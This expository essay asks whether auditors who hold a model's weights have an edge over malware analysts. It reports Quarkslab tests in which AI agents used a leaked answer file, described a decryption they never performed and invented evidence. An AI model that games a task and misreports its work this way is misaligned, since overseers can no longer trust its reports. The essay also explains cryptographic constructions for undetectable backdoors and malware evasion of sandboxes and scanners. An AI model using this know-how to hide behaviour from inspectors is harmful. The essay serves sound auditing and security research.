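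A black-box auditor who can see scores could estimate these gradients by changing each input slightly. That takes two extra queries here, but about a million for a model with a million inputs. An auditor with the weights can calculate all the gradients in one backward pass, which usually takes no more than a few times the computation of an ordinary run. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones.

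An auditor could look for a backdoor by searching for one small change that turns many different refusals into approvals. Finding such a change doesn't prove that anyone planted it, because clean models also have inputs that make them fail in strange ways. Sometimes the gradients are also zero, so they can't guide the search. If an applicant has an income of $10,000 and debts of $20,000, the toy model calculates 2 − 6 = −4, replaces this with zero and subtracts 1. The score stays at −1 after any small change in income or debts, so both gradients are zero. A trigger that requires an exact string of 128 digits could create the same problem.

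Text also makes gradients harder to use, because an auditor can replace a word but can't change it slightly. Some methods use gradients to choose promising word replacements and then test them. Others change the activations directly, which makes gradients easier to use but can produce activations that no real text would cause.

Symbolic execution instead represents the day in the file-deleting program as an unknown, d, finds the condition d = 13 and solves it. If it can examine every path through a program, it can also prove that no input leads to the harmful instruction. But the number of paths can double with every decision in the code, so 40 independent decisions can create about a trillion paths. Gradients scale much better to large systems, so AI auditors have the edge of needing less computation, but a failed gradient search doesn't prove that there is no trigger.

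### Comparing a model with its predecessor

A malware analyst who has the old and new versions of a program can use patch comparison to skip the code that stayed the same. An update that adds the check for the 13th might change one function out of thousands, and the analyst can start with that function.

When a model has been trained further, comparing the two versions' activations on the same inputs is usually more useful than comparing their weights. The extra training can change a large share of the weights slightly, so the auditor may end up with billions of small differences and no obvious place to start.

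Anthropic compared two versions of a model this way, using a message from a user who had taken a dangerous dose of medication, apparently without realising it. In the version with additional training as an assistant, the lens showed "WARNING" while the model was still reading the message. In the earlier version, "WARNING" appeared only once the model had begun to respond. The two finished answers might not have revealed this difference in timing.

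Both kinds of comparison need a trustworthy earlier version, because a backdoor that was already there won't show up as a change in the weights or the code. Patch comparison is better for locating a change, while running two models side by side is a good way to learn what the change does.

### Retraining a model

Auditors can also retrain a model to look for abilities that its developer tried to suppress. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a language model's safety restrictions. If a model starts giving detailed help with a crime after training on only a few examples, it probably had much of the relevant knowledge already.

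The inference gets weaker as the number of examples grows, because the auditor may be teaching the ability instead of uncovering it. Retraining also changes the evidence, so the auditor should keep an untouched copy. Some researchers use retraining to try to remove backdoors without finding them first.

A malware analyst can rewrite a binary, but has to know which instructions to change. Analysts have no standard way to make a computer calculate the edits from 100 examples of the desired behaviour. Retraining is therefore the clearest example of a technique that is routine with weights and has no close equivalent for malware.

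### Machine code has a manual

The main objection is that a malware analyst can look up what each instruction does. On most desktop processors, the two bytes 3C 0D mean "compare the value in a certain storage slot with 13". The processor's manual gives this meaning, which is the same in every program.

A weight also has an exact meaning in a narrow sense, since a weight of −3 means "multiply by −3". This is informative in the toy model because we know the number being multiplied is the applicant's debt. In a large model, that number might be an activation that combines parts of many concepts, and no manual lists those concepts.

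In a 2022 essay, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah compared reverse engineering a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program. He likened the weights to the program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the program's memory. An analyst has to work out what a memory location represents before the code makes sense, and an interpretability researcher has to do the same for patterns of activations.

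A manual helps a malware analyst less than it seems to. It explains what "compare with 13" means but not why the program makes the comparison, so the analyst still has to discover that the value is a date. But ordinary programs at least have separate memory locations and functions that people designed, while an AI auditor first has to find the equivalent of the variables because of superposition.

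Byrnes thought this difference was large. He wrote that it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a language model outputs "apple" instead of "banana". For the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, people who know the source code could often explain a behaviour in minutes. Malware analysts usually lack the source code, so they are worse off than the people in his example. In the comments on his post, Kaj Sotala doubted the estimate of decades and expected researchers to have fairly rigorous tools for such questions in less than a decade.

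The tools available in 2026 partly support Sotala. Anthropic's researchers could show that a model answered "8" because it had first identified a spider. This explanation is useful but partial, because they did not trace every calculation from the question to "spider" and from "spider" to "8". *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* describes the general problem as "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on in there".

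### How much current methods explain

No single figure measures how much of a model researchers understand, and the published figures measure different things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced the steps behind individual answers and reported gaining satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This success rate on selected prompts doesn't measure what share of the model's calculations they could explain.

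In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI researchers tested a sparse autoencoder with 16 million patterns on GPT-4. When they replaced some of the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The reconstruction kept much of the information in the activations but lost enough to hurt performance. An autoencoder can also rebuild an activation without anyone understanding the patterns in it.

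*Verbalizable Representations* reports that the patterns the Jacobian lens can read account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations at any layer. This figure may understate their importance, because when the researchers removed the most active of these patterns, the model still wrote fluently but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero.

The remaining 90 per cent is still a problem for an auditor. It includes much of the model's routine processing, but it could also contain a backdoor, which needs only a little calculation to recognise a trigger and change an answer.

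## The case against an edge: malware that defeats analysts who hold the whole program

Malware analysts have a manual for every instruction in a program, yet they often fail to work out what the program is for, or work it out too late to matter. A sceptic can argue that auditors with access to all of a model's weights are therefore unlikely to establish much either.

The strength of this argument depends on what it means for malware to defeat an analyst. An automatic scanner may miss a malicious file that a person would have recognised. A person may understand the file, but only by spending more time than anyone has. In rare cases, no amount of work on the file will reveal what it contains.

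### From raw bytes to a test run

*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) follows a planted backdoor through the stages of static analysis. The analyst starts with a long row of bytes, including e8 b7 4c fd ff. A *disassembler* translates these five bytes into the instruction "call system", which makes the operating system run a line of text as a command. A *decompiler* then tries to reconstruct something like the source code. The call is still recognisable, but the programmer's names are lost, so the decompiler uses labels such as FUN_00130550 and local_148 instead. The analyst has to work out that local_148 holds text a stranger sent over the network.

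For dynamic analysis, the isolated machine is usually a *sandbox*, which records which files the program changes and which servers it contacts.

Malware authors try to disrupt each stage of analysis. *Packing* compresses or encrypts the program and adds a small routine that restores it at run time. A disassembler applied to the packed file finds the routine and what looks like random data. Other techniques leave the instructions in the file but rewrite them so that disassemblers misread them and decompilers produce pages of meaningless code. *Static Disassembly of Obfuscated Binaries*, by Kruegel, Robertson and colleagues, reports that such techniques stopped the leading disassemblers of the time from correctly translating a substantial fraction of a program. The paper's improved methods recovered much of it.

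Packing and rewriting offer less protection once the program runs, because the processor needs the real instructions. Many malware writers therefore also try to detect the sandbox. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) describes StealC, an information-stealing program that checks the computer's language and how much memory it has, because sandboxes often have little. StealC also quits after a fixed date, so an analyst who ran it a day late would see it close without contacting its server.

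### Scanners that stop recognising a worm

A traditional virus scanner searches files for byte sequences from known malware. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) tested how easily a malware author could escape this search. They first confirmed that four commercial scanners each recognised the same three worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer. Then they used a tool to rewrite the worms' code without changing what it did.

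Two of the scanners now missed all three worms, and the other two missed one each. The remaining detections depended on a few bytes in the worms' stored data, and they disappeared when the researchers changed those bytes.

They also tried a research tool that looked for behaviour instead of fixed bytes. It searched for code that finds the program's own file and copies it elsewhere, which is how these worms spread. The tool detected the original worms but none of the rewritten ones.

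The rewriting relied on what the researchers call an *opaque constant*, a calculation that always produces the same number, although a static tool can't easily determine which. As a simple illustration, n × (n + 1) is even for every whole number n, so a program that tests whether it is even will always take the same path. A tool that doesn't account for this has to consider both paths, and the possibilities multiply with each further test.

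In the strongest version, finding the number exactly means solving a logic puzzle from a family called *NP-hard*, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. But NP-hardness concerns the hardest puzzles in the family, and any particular one may be easy. The difficulty also applies only to static analysis, because the processor calculates the number whenever the program runs, and an analyst can then read it from memory. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that most such transformations become ineffective once the code runs.

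Scanners have changed a great deal since 2007, but new malware still gets past them. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes a program that stole data from Macs. Somebody submitted it on 18 October 2025 to VirusTotal, which checks files with more than 70 antivirus engines, and none of the engines flagged it that day. Three flagged it on 27 October, and eleven did by 28 October.

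### What Cohen's theorem rules out

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no virus scanner can be perfect. Suppose a scanner could correctly identify whether any program was a virus, meaning that it spreads. Somebody could then write a program that runs the scanner on itself, does nothing if the scanner classifies it as a virus, and spreads otherwise. The scanner would be wrong about this program either way, so it couldn't be correct for every program.

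Moser and colleagues note that it is undecidable in general whether a piece of code shows a given behaviour. This means no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every piece of code.

The theorem implies very little about any single program, though. Cohen's contrary program defeats one scanner, but an analyst who reads it can see what it does, and a different scanner might classify it correctly. A scanner can also avoid the contradiction by sometimes returning "don't know", or by making mistakes in only one direction. For example, a scanner that flags every file never misses a virus, but its false alarms make it useless.

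Cohen's theorem applies even less to a single pass through a neural network. A model that accepts a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs and always finishes its calculation, so an auditor could in principle try every input. That search would take too long, as it would for the loan program's 128-digit string, but the theorem doesn't address search time. An AI agent that can write programs and keep unlimited notes is closer to the case Cohen had in mind.

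### Ten hours for one file

A skilled person can analyse most malware that gets past a scanner. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) reports that an expert often needs about ten hours to characterise one malicious binary. It also cites *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019), whose participants had 3 to 21 years of experience and reported taking from hours to weeks.

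Even small exercises take a long time. *RE-mind* (2022) recorded 33 experts and 39 novices studying two unfamiliar programs. The recordings total 16,325 minutes, or nearly four hours per person.

Analysts can spend this long on one important file but not on every file that might be malicious. VirusTotal receives more than two million files a day. At ten hours each, examining 1 per cent of them would take 200,000 hours of expert work a day, or 25,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Quintero and colleagues say that even large operations have examined fewer than 1 per cent of new files this closely.

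Malware can succeed even if analysts eventually understand it. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2024) describes malware authors as aiming to delay analysts until the malware has earned enough money or caused enough damage. For example, a program that steals passwords for three weeks before anyone understands it may have already achieved its author's aim.

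Sandbox checks add to the delay. An analyst who finds one usually skips it with a debugger or patches it out of the program, then runs the program again and looks for the next. Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2024) interviewed expert analysts for *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice* because earlier work had found that evasive malware was still "a daunting challenge" despite much research on countermeasures.

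### AI agents and the BinaryAudit benchmark

If the problem is a shortage of experts, AI systems might be able to do some of their work. Grabowski and colleagues describe BinaryAudit, a benchmark from the software company Quesma that tests this. They planted backdoors in open-source network programs, including a web server and a program that assigns network addresses to computers. They gave AI agents the compiled programs without the source code, along with standard analysis tools such as Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency. To pass most tasks, an agent had to find the backdoor and give the address of the function that contained it.

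The researchers did not seriously try to obfuscate these backdoors, and they thought a skilled person could spot them relatively easily. Claude Opus 4.6 still found only 49 per cent of them. Across all models, agents reported a problem in 28 per cent of tests on clean programs.

Claude Opus 4.5 once found the web server's backdoor within five minutes. It noticed that one of the server's 26 libraries used a function for running commands, and it traced the function's caller. It was partly lucky, because the caller's name, li_check_debug_header, had survived in the library and looked suspicious.

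Claude Opus 4.6 failed on a backdoor that the researchers called "embarrassingly obvious". Seven added lines of source code made the program run any command that arrived in a certain type of network message. The model found the right function and saw that it ran commands, but assumed this was a normal feature of the program. It never checked where the commands came from. The model had read the relevant instructions and misjudged them, so the failure was not due to a lack of access to the code.

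Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, which lists results for 26 models on 33 tasks, also reports a 49 per cent detection rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Newer models don't always do better. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex scored 46 per cent at its highest effort setting, while the later GPT-5.4 scored 18 per cent at the same setting. The top-scoring models were released by February 2026, so their scores probably understate what the best agents could do by the end of that year.

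### False alarms when infections are rare

Whether a detection rate of 49 per cent is useful for a first pass through a large collection of files depends mostly on the number of false alarms. In Quesma's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrongly flagged 17 per cent of clean programs.

Suppose a company uses it to check 100,000 files, of which one in a thousand has a backdoor. The model finds 49 of the 100 infected files and misses 51. It also flags 17 per cent of the 99,900 clean files, which makes 16,983 false alarms. The chance that a flagged file really has a backdoor is:

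(0.001 × 0.49) ÷ (0.001 × 0.49 + 0.999 × 0.17) ≈ 0.003

About one alarm in 350 is real. If an analyst could dismiss each false alarm in an hour, the company would spend about 350 hours for every backdoor it found, and it would still miss half of them. Lowering the false positive rate makes far more difference than raising the detection rate could:

| False positive rate | Backdoors found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
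|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 49 | 16,983 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 49 | 999 | 5% |
| 0.001% | 49 | 1 | 98% |

Grabowski and colleagues say that a practical malware detector needs a false positive rate below 0.001 per cent, the figure in the last row. Quesma recorded no false alarms for GPT-5.2 Codex at its highest setting, which is much more promising, but a small benchmark can't establish such a low rate. A model that wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean files would still have about a one in five chance of flagging none in a sample of 30. In the example, that model would produce about 5,000 false alarms.

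### Analysts often win, and AI is lowering their costs

The sceptic's account leaves out many successes. Michał Kowalczyk, who helped design BinaryAudit, is known for finding malicious code in Polish trains after a suspicious malfunction. Many evasion tricks also stop working as defenders learn about them. Sui and colleagues ran a public collection of 228 sandbox checks against four major sandboxes, and only 17 got past any of them.

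The same researchers used language models to deal with malware that does detect a sandbox. A model reads the record of instructions leading up to the point where the malware quit and proposes a place to intervene. The system then reruns the malware with that change, and if it still quits, the model tries again. This worked for 79 per cent of 334 real samples. Success means that the program ran further than before, so an analyst might still have plenty left to discover, but the system automates some of the slowest work.

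VirusTotal has tested AI analysis on a larger scale. On the day the Mac program described above arrived, the service received 9,981 Apple programs it had never seen before. Its AI system, which reads a shortened description of each program's code, flagged 164 of them, while the antivirus engines together flagged 67. Quintero and colleagues say the AI found nearly 100 programs that every engine had missed, although many were adware, game cheats and other doubtful software rather than clear malware. The AI also helped identify 30 false alarms from Microsoft's engine, which Microsoft confirmed and fixed.

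These are VirusTotal's figures for its own product, and nobody knows how much malware both methods missed. The AI also raised false alarms. It correctly described how one component of a programming tool communicated with other software, but wrongly concluded that the component was malicious.

In 2026, Quarkslab, a security company that designs software protections, tested whether AI agents had made obfuscation pointless. It gave agents a series of increasingly protected programs and asked them to recover hidden text. They took about 45 minutes on average to get text out of protected code. The agents found the part of the program that decoded the text and ran it separately, without working out how the rest functioned. They never undid the obfuscation, even when the company used Claude Opus 5.

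This is a problem for anyone who relies on obfuscation to keep a secret, but the agents' reports were not always truthful. One agent found a file of answers that the testers had left in its workspace by mistake. It returned the correct text with a fluent account of a decryption it had never performed. In other tests, agents mistook Quarkslab's protective code for spyware and sometimes invented evidence for this. They sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

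AI assistance therefore saves more work in getting an answer than in getting a trustworthy one. It still weakens the claim that AI auditors have an edge over malware analysts. Any comparison based on ten hours of human work per file is already out of date for simpler malware, and will probably become less accurate as the agents improve.

### Gauss and the missing key

De Sutter and colleagues reviewed 571 papers on software protection and concluded that, given enough time and resources, people with white-box access to a program "will always succeed". Their conclusion covers protections in practical use. They left out cryptographic methods such as indistinguishability obfuscation because they considered them unready. According to Quarkslab, white-box attacks succeed because a program that contains everything needed to produce its secrets must eventually reveal them to someone who can run it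 and watch.

The security company Kaspersky announced the discovery of the Gauss spyware in 2012 and counted more than 2,500 infections, most of them in the Middle East. Its researchers worked out how Gauss was built, what its main modules did and how it communicated. They could not decrypt one payload that it carried on infected USB sticks, because Gauss did not contain everything needed to decrypt it.

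*The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, explains why analysts who had the whole program could not decrypt its payload. When somebody plugged in an infected USB stick, the malware collected the names of certain folders on the computer and combined them in pairs. It put each pair through a one-way function 10,000 times and compared the result with a value stored in the malware. If they matched, it used the same pair to calculate the key and decrypt the payload, which stayed encrypted on every other computer.

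The analysts could read every step of this procedure and the stored value, but they didn't have the pair of names, which existed only on the target's computer. They knew that one name began with an unusual character, perhaps an Arabic or Hebrew letter or the symbol "~", and tried millions of combinations without success.

Millions of guesses might achieve little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one name has ten letters from an alphabet of 30, and the other is one of 1,000 common folder names. There are about 6 × 10^17 pairs, and each guess takes 10,000 steps. A machine that performed 100 billion steps a second would need almost 1,900 years to try them all. Somebody with access to the right computer could find the correct pair in moments by listing its folders.

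*On Gauss* (2012) points out that the malware used ciphers that already seemed archaic. It didn't need stronger ones, because the analysts were held up by the missing names. Boldizsár Bencsáth, a security researcher, told Dark Reading that he didn't expect anyone to open the payload without more information from victims (*Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption*). Nobody appears to have published its contents since.

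An analyst can get past StealC's sandbox check by skipping it, but skipping the check in Gauss would achieve nothing, because the program would still have no key. *Execution Guardrails*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attackers' methods, calls Gauss's technique *environmental keying* and lists later malware that used versions of it. One program, ROKRAT, needs the name of the victim's computer to decrypt important parts of its text. Some of this malware is easier to decrypt than Gauss, since an analyst who gets it from a victim's computer may be able to get the key there too.

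### Which failures carry over to weights

Automatic scanners for AI models can easily fail in the same way. If a developer can obtain an auditor's scanner, it can keep changing a model until the scanner passes it, much as Moser and colleagues changed the worms. Auditors also have fewer examples to learn from. Antivirus companies have large collections of real malware, and a worm that infects thousands of computers leaves thousands of nearly identical copies. Auditors have no comparable collection of models whose developers secretly planted something in them.

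Expense also limits audits of AI models, but there are far fewer models to check. VirusTotal handles millions of files a day, while a large AI developer releases only a few major models a year. Auditors could spend months on each one and investigate a rate of false alarms that would overwhelm a malware team. Each alarm might also be more likely to be correct. If one model in ten had a hidden behaviour, a scanner with Gemini's detection rate of 49 per cent and false alarm rate of 17 per cent would be right about one alarm in four, instead of one in 350. However, nobody knows what proportion of models have hidden behaviours.

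Extra time also helps a model auditor less than a malware analyst. An analyst can often get past obfuscation by running the program, but an auditor who runs a model gets only activations, which are hard to interpret even if the developer hasn't tried to hide anything.

The Gauss example applies less readily to AI models, because Gauss depended on keeping a necessary piece of information out of the program. A model's developer could do something similar by building a one-way function into the network and keeping the trigger secret, like the programmer of the loan software that compared each application with a stored value. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a mechanism, so this threat requires somebody who wants to hide a behaviour and knows enough cryptography to do it.

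Kaspersky's researchers at least knew that Gauss had a locked payload, because the encrypted block stood out from the code around it. They could therefore warn people and advise them to remove the malware. In a large neural network, a few million weights holding such a payload would look much like the billions of others that nobody can explain, and the auditor might never learn that there was anything to unlock.

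## The case against an edge: proofs that a backdoor can be hidden from anyone who reads the weights

Analysts could at least see the locked payload in Gauss. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a developer can hide the existence of a backdoor from an inspector who has every weight. The proofs cover every efficient method of inspection, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

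In their example, a bank's outside trainer, Snoogle, plants a backdoor in the bank's loan classifier and sells approvals as a "profile-cleaning" service. The classifier passes the bank's accuracy test, so the bank wants another test that would reveal the backdoor before it starts lending.

### A guessing game between trainer and inspector

The proofs need an exact definition of "undetectable". It starts from an honest training method, Train, which is the one the bank asked for. A backdoor then consists of two algorithms:

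- **Backdoor** trains a classifier in place of Train, and returns both the classifier and a backdoor key.
- **Activate** takes an input x and the key, and returns a slightly different input x′ that gets the opposite answer from the classifier.

Snoogle runs Backdoor once, delivers the classifier and keeps the key. It runs Activate again for each paying customer.

Now imagine a game. A referee secretly tosses a coin and uses Train if it lands heads and Backdoor if it lands tails. The inspector examines the resulting classifier and guesses which algorithm produced it. The inspector's *advantage* is the difference between two probabilities:

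advantage = | P(answers "backdoored" when it is) − P(answers "backdoored" when it is clean) |

An inspector who labels 52 per cent of backdoored classifiers and 50 per cent of clean ones as backdoored has an advantage of 0.02 and guesses correctly 51 per cent of the time.

In the black-box version of the game, the inspector can only query the classifier, while in the white-box version it gets the classifier's complete description, including all the weights. The trainer chooses a security setting n, such as the length of the key. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient inspector's advantage is *negligible*, meaning that as n grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every power of n. For example, an advantage of 2^−n is negligible, but 1/n is not.

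The inspector may know exactly how Backdoor works, as long as the key stays secret. This makes the hider's task much harder than in the worm experiments, where the researchers rewrote worms to get past existing scanners. Here the hider goes first, and the inspector can design a test specifically for the hider's method. If the backdoor is still undetectable, no efficient inspection of the weights can guarantee that a model of that type has no backdoor.

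The definition also rules out detection by the accuracy test, because an inspector could win the game by measuring accuracy if Backdoor produced noticeably less accurate classifiers than Train.

### A signature check beside the classifier

The first construction works for any classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues introduce it with a simple version that has an obvious weakness. In this version, Snoogle divides the numbers in an application into n groups and adds a small component to the network that checks whether each group has an odd or even number of non-negative entries. The component compares the results with a secret list of n odds and evens, and overrides the classifier if all n match.

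With four groups, an application would pass by accident one time in 16. With 256 groups, an application would almost never pass by accident, but Snoogle can make any application pass by changing the sign of at most one number in each group. But the secret list is in the network, so anyone who reads the weights can copy it and start a rival profile-cleaning service.

A *digital signature* solves Snoogle's problem. A signature scheme has a private key for producing signatures and a public key for checking them. Phones use such schemes to check that a software update came from the manufacturer. Every phone contains the public key, but having it doesn't help the phone's owner forge an update.

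Snoogle puts the public key in the network and keeps the private key as its backdoor key. The network treats each application as three parts: most of the application (w), one binary digit for the answer Snoogle wants (y), and the digits where a signature might be (σ). It then follows this rule:

- If σ is a valid signature of w and y, give the answer in y.
- Otherwise, give the ordinary classifier's answer.

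To get a loan approved, Snoogle sets y to "approve", signs w and y with its private key, and writes the signature into σ. For a 256-bit signature, this changes at most 257 bits.

The last digits of a loan amount could not hold 256 binary digits, which carry as much information as 77 decimal digits. But Snoogle could store them in a scanned application, using the brightness of one pixel for each binary digit, and nobody looking at the scan would notice.

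Suppose that exactly one 256-digit signature is valid for each application. The chance that a random string is the right one is:

2^−256 ≈ 8.6 × 10^−78

If the bank had run a billion billion random tests every second since the universe began, its chance of having found a valid signature would be about 4 × 10^−42.

The backdoored classifier gives the same answer as the original on every input without a valid signature. To tell the two apart by submitting inputs, even an inspector who chooses them cleverly would have to forge a signature. The black-box result needs only the very common assumption that one-way functions exist, because secure signature schemes can be built from them.

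### Seeing the check without finding a trigger

An inspector with the weights may be able to see the signature check, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. They also designed a four-layer version that could sit alongside a deeper classifier without adding depth. They thought this version would look more like an ordinary trained network but could not prove that it was undetectable.

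An inspector who can see the check still can't pass it. The proof shows that no efficient procedure can find any input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ, even with the full description of the backdoored classifier. An auditor may therefore be able to detect a backdoor without being able to find its trigger.

An auditor who found the check but no trigger could not show the bank a single wrongly approved loan. Snoogle might say the component was a watermark to prove who trained the classifier, a use researchers have proposed for backdoors. Volkswagen's documentation similarly presented its defeat device as a way to control engine noise.

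White-box access would help the auditor answer this excuse. The auditor could edit the activations so that the network behaved as if the signature were valid, and would then see it output the answer in y instead of the classifier's own. The auditor would not need a working trigger to learn what the backdoor does, because Snoogle's signature check controls when the backdoor activates but does not encrypt its behavior. The same method fails on Gauss, because skipping its check leaves the payload encrypted.

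An auditor who finds the check can also recommend that the bank reject the classifier. A backdoor that leaves no sign in the weights is more worrying for the auditor.

### Hiding the key in random numbers

The second construction uses a training method known as *random Fourier features*. The network has one hidden layer, which means one layer of calculations between its inputs and its output. It computes a score:

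score(x) = w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m))

The bank approves the loan if the score is positive. Each g is a list of random numbers from a bell curve, one for each input. To compute g·x, the computer multiplies each input by its matching number in g and adds up the results. Each b is a random number between 0 and 1. The computer draws the g's and b's once and never changes them, so training sets only the final weights, w₁ to w_m.

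The backdoor works because a cosine reverses sign when its angle shifts by half a turn, one and a half turns, or two and a half. Snoogle therefore needs a key for which g·key is very close to a half-integer, such as 1.5 or −2.5, for every g in the network. Adding this key to an application reverses the sign of every cosine and so reverses the score.

A toy version with two inputs and two cosines shows this. Let g₁ = (0.3, −1.2), b₁ = 0.7, g₂ = (−0.8, 1.7) and b₂ = 0.1, with final weights of −0.8 and 0.6. The key is (1, −1), because g₁·key = 1.5 and g₂·key = −2.5.

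| | Original application (2, 1) | With the key added (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| First cosine | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| Second cosine | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Score | −0.46 | 0.46 |
| Answer | Refuse | Approve |

The change is large here because there are only two inputs. For an application with d inputs, the key can change as few as d^(1/c) of them, where c is a whole number that Snoogle chooses. With 10,000 inputs and c = 2, the key can change as few as 100.

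A larger c makes the change harder to spot but weakens the protection in practice. The proof relies on a problem with one dimension for each input the key changes, and such problems are easy to solve when they have few dimensions. With c = 4, the key would change only ten inputs, too few for the proof to offer useful security.

### Continuous Learning With Errors

Snoogle chooses the key first and then draws lists of random numbers that fit it. An inspector might notice that these lists are not ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by using a problem called *Continuous Learning With Errors*, which Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced in 2021.

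The problem involves many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of d numbers from a bell curve and z is a number between 0 and 1. In the clean version, z is random and has nothing to do with y. In the other version:

z = γ(y·s) + e (mod 1)

Here s is a secret direction, γ is a large scaling factor, e is a small random error and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. If γ(y·s) is 7.31 and e is 0.01, then z is 0.32. Someone who knows s can calculate 7.31 and see that its fractional part, 0.31, is close to z. Anyone else has to tell whether the pairs come from the clean version or this one without knowing s.

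Snoogle needs only the y's for which z is close to one half, because γ(y·s) is close to a half-integer for those y's. It uses these lists as the g's in its network, and its key is γ times s. To spread the key thinly over a large application, it puts the tampered numbers at a few random positions and fills the rest with ordinary random numbers.

Researchers call the resulting pattern "Gaussian pancakes" because the lists lie in thin parallel layers when plotted as points. In 100 dimensions, γ would be at least 20, so neighbouring layers would be at most 0.05 apart on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An inspector who looked along exactly the right direction would see the layers, but from almost any other direction they would overlap and look like an ordinary bell curve.

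Some earlier backdoor detectors use *spectral* methods, which search for directions in which data vary unusually. These methods don't work here because the points vary by almost the normal amount even along the secret direction. An inspector with unlimited time could find the backdoor by trying every direction, so it is undetectable computationally but not statistically.

### Why a detector would also solve a lattice problem

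A *lattice* is the grid of points you can reach by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some starting arrows. With the starting arrows (5, 3) and (8, 5), for example, five of the first minus three of the second gives (1, 0), which is much shorter than either. Finding short arrows is easy in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions nobody knows an efficient method that always gets reasonably close to the shortest, even with a quantum computer.

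The proof's first step is to suppose that an inspector could reliably recognise Snoogle's backdoored classifiers. Someone trying to find out whether a set of lists were ordinary random numbers or Gaussian pancakes could use them as the g's in a network, complete the training honestly and give the classifier to the inspector. The classifier would be exactly what Train produces if the lists were ordinary, and exactly what Backdoor produces if they were pancakes. The inspector's answer would therefore reveal which kind of lists they were.

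For the second step, Bruna and co-authors proved that anyone who could efficiently recognise such patterns could also use a quantum computer to efficiently find approximately short vectors in any lattice. If that can't be done efficiently, no inspector can efficiently recognise the patterns.

The theorem assumes that the lattice problem is hard, which nobody has proved. But cryptographers rely on this type of problem for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, so a general method of detecting these backdoors would also be a major breakthrough in codebreaking.

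This protection is stronger than that in the worm experiments, which relied on puzzles that are hard only in the worst case. Bruna and her co-authors showed that an inspector who succeeded on randomly generated pancakes could also solve the underlying lattice problem for every lattice of the relevant size, including the hardest.

The theorem shows that the difficulty of detection grows faster than any polynomial, but it doesn't specify how large a classifier must be before detection becomes impractical. A designer would still have to choose sizes large enough to resist the best known attacks, as designers of encryption do.

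### Tampering only with the random numbers

Apart from the random numbers, Snoogle follows the bank's instructions exactly. It uses the training method the bank asked for and the data the bank supplied, and it trains the final weights honestly. If the bank demanded a mathematical proof that Snoogle had performed every step correctly, Snoogle could provide one.

Snoogle could even hand over the random numbers and the training data. The bank couldn't check whether the numbers were truly random, because an efficient test for that would also solve the lattice problem.

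The bank can, however, control where the random numbers come from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that it could supply them itself, require Snoogle to prove that it drew them properly, or have several servers generate them together so that one honest server is enough. The first option resembles the rule that a financial auditor must receive a bank's confirmation directly, since both checks depend on keeping the suspect away from the evidence while somebody creates it.

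These precautions are laborious, because proving that a long calculation was correct takes considerably more work than doing it. They also assume that the bank knows which training method it wants. If the bank is paying for Snoogle's expertise as well as its computers, there may be no agreed procedure to check. An auditor who arrives after training can't use these precautions and has only the finished weights and whatever records Snoogle kept.

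### A weaker proof for ReLU networks

The third construction replaces the cosine with a *ReLU*, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The toy loan model used one to replace a negative result with zero. ReLUs are much more common in practice than cosines, but the network is again very simple. It multiplies the inputs by random weights, applies the ReLUs, averages the results and approves the loan if the average exceeds a threshold.

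The random weights vary equally in every direction in the clean version, but slightly more along one secret direction, which involves only a few inputs, in the backdoored version. Adding a large enough multiple of this direction to an application makes the numbers entering the ReLUs vary more. Because the ReLUs turn negative numbers into zeros, this wider spread raises the average of their outputs above the threshold.

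Detecting the extra variation is a problem called *sparse PCA*. Its presumed difficulty rests on the *planted clique* conjecture. In a group of n people, each pair are friends with probability one half, but somebody may have secretly chosen k of them and made them all friends with one another. Researchers believe no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether this has happened if k is much smaller than the square root of n. The conjecture is still in use, and *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) bases a form of public-key encryption partly on it.

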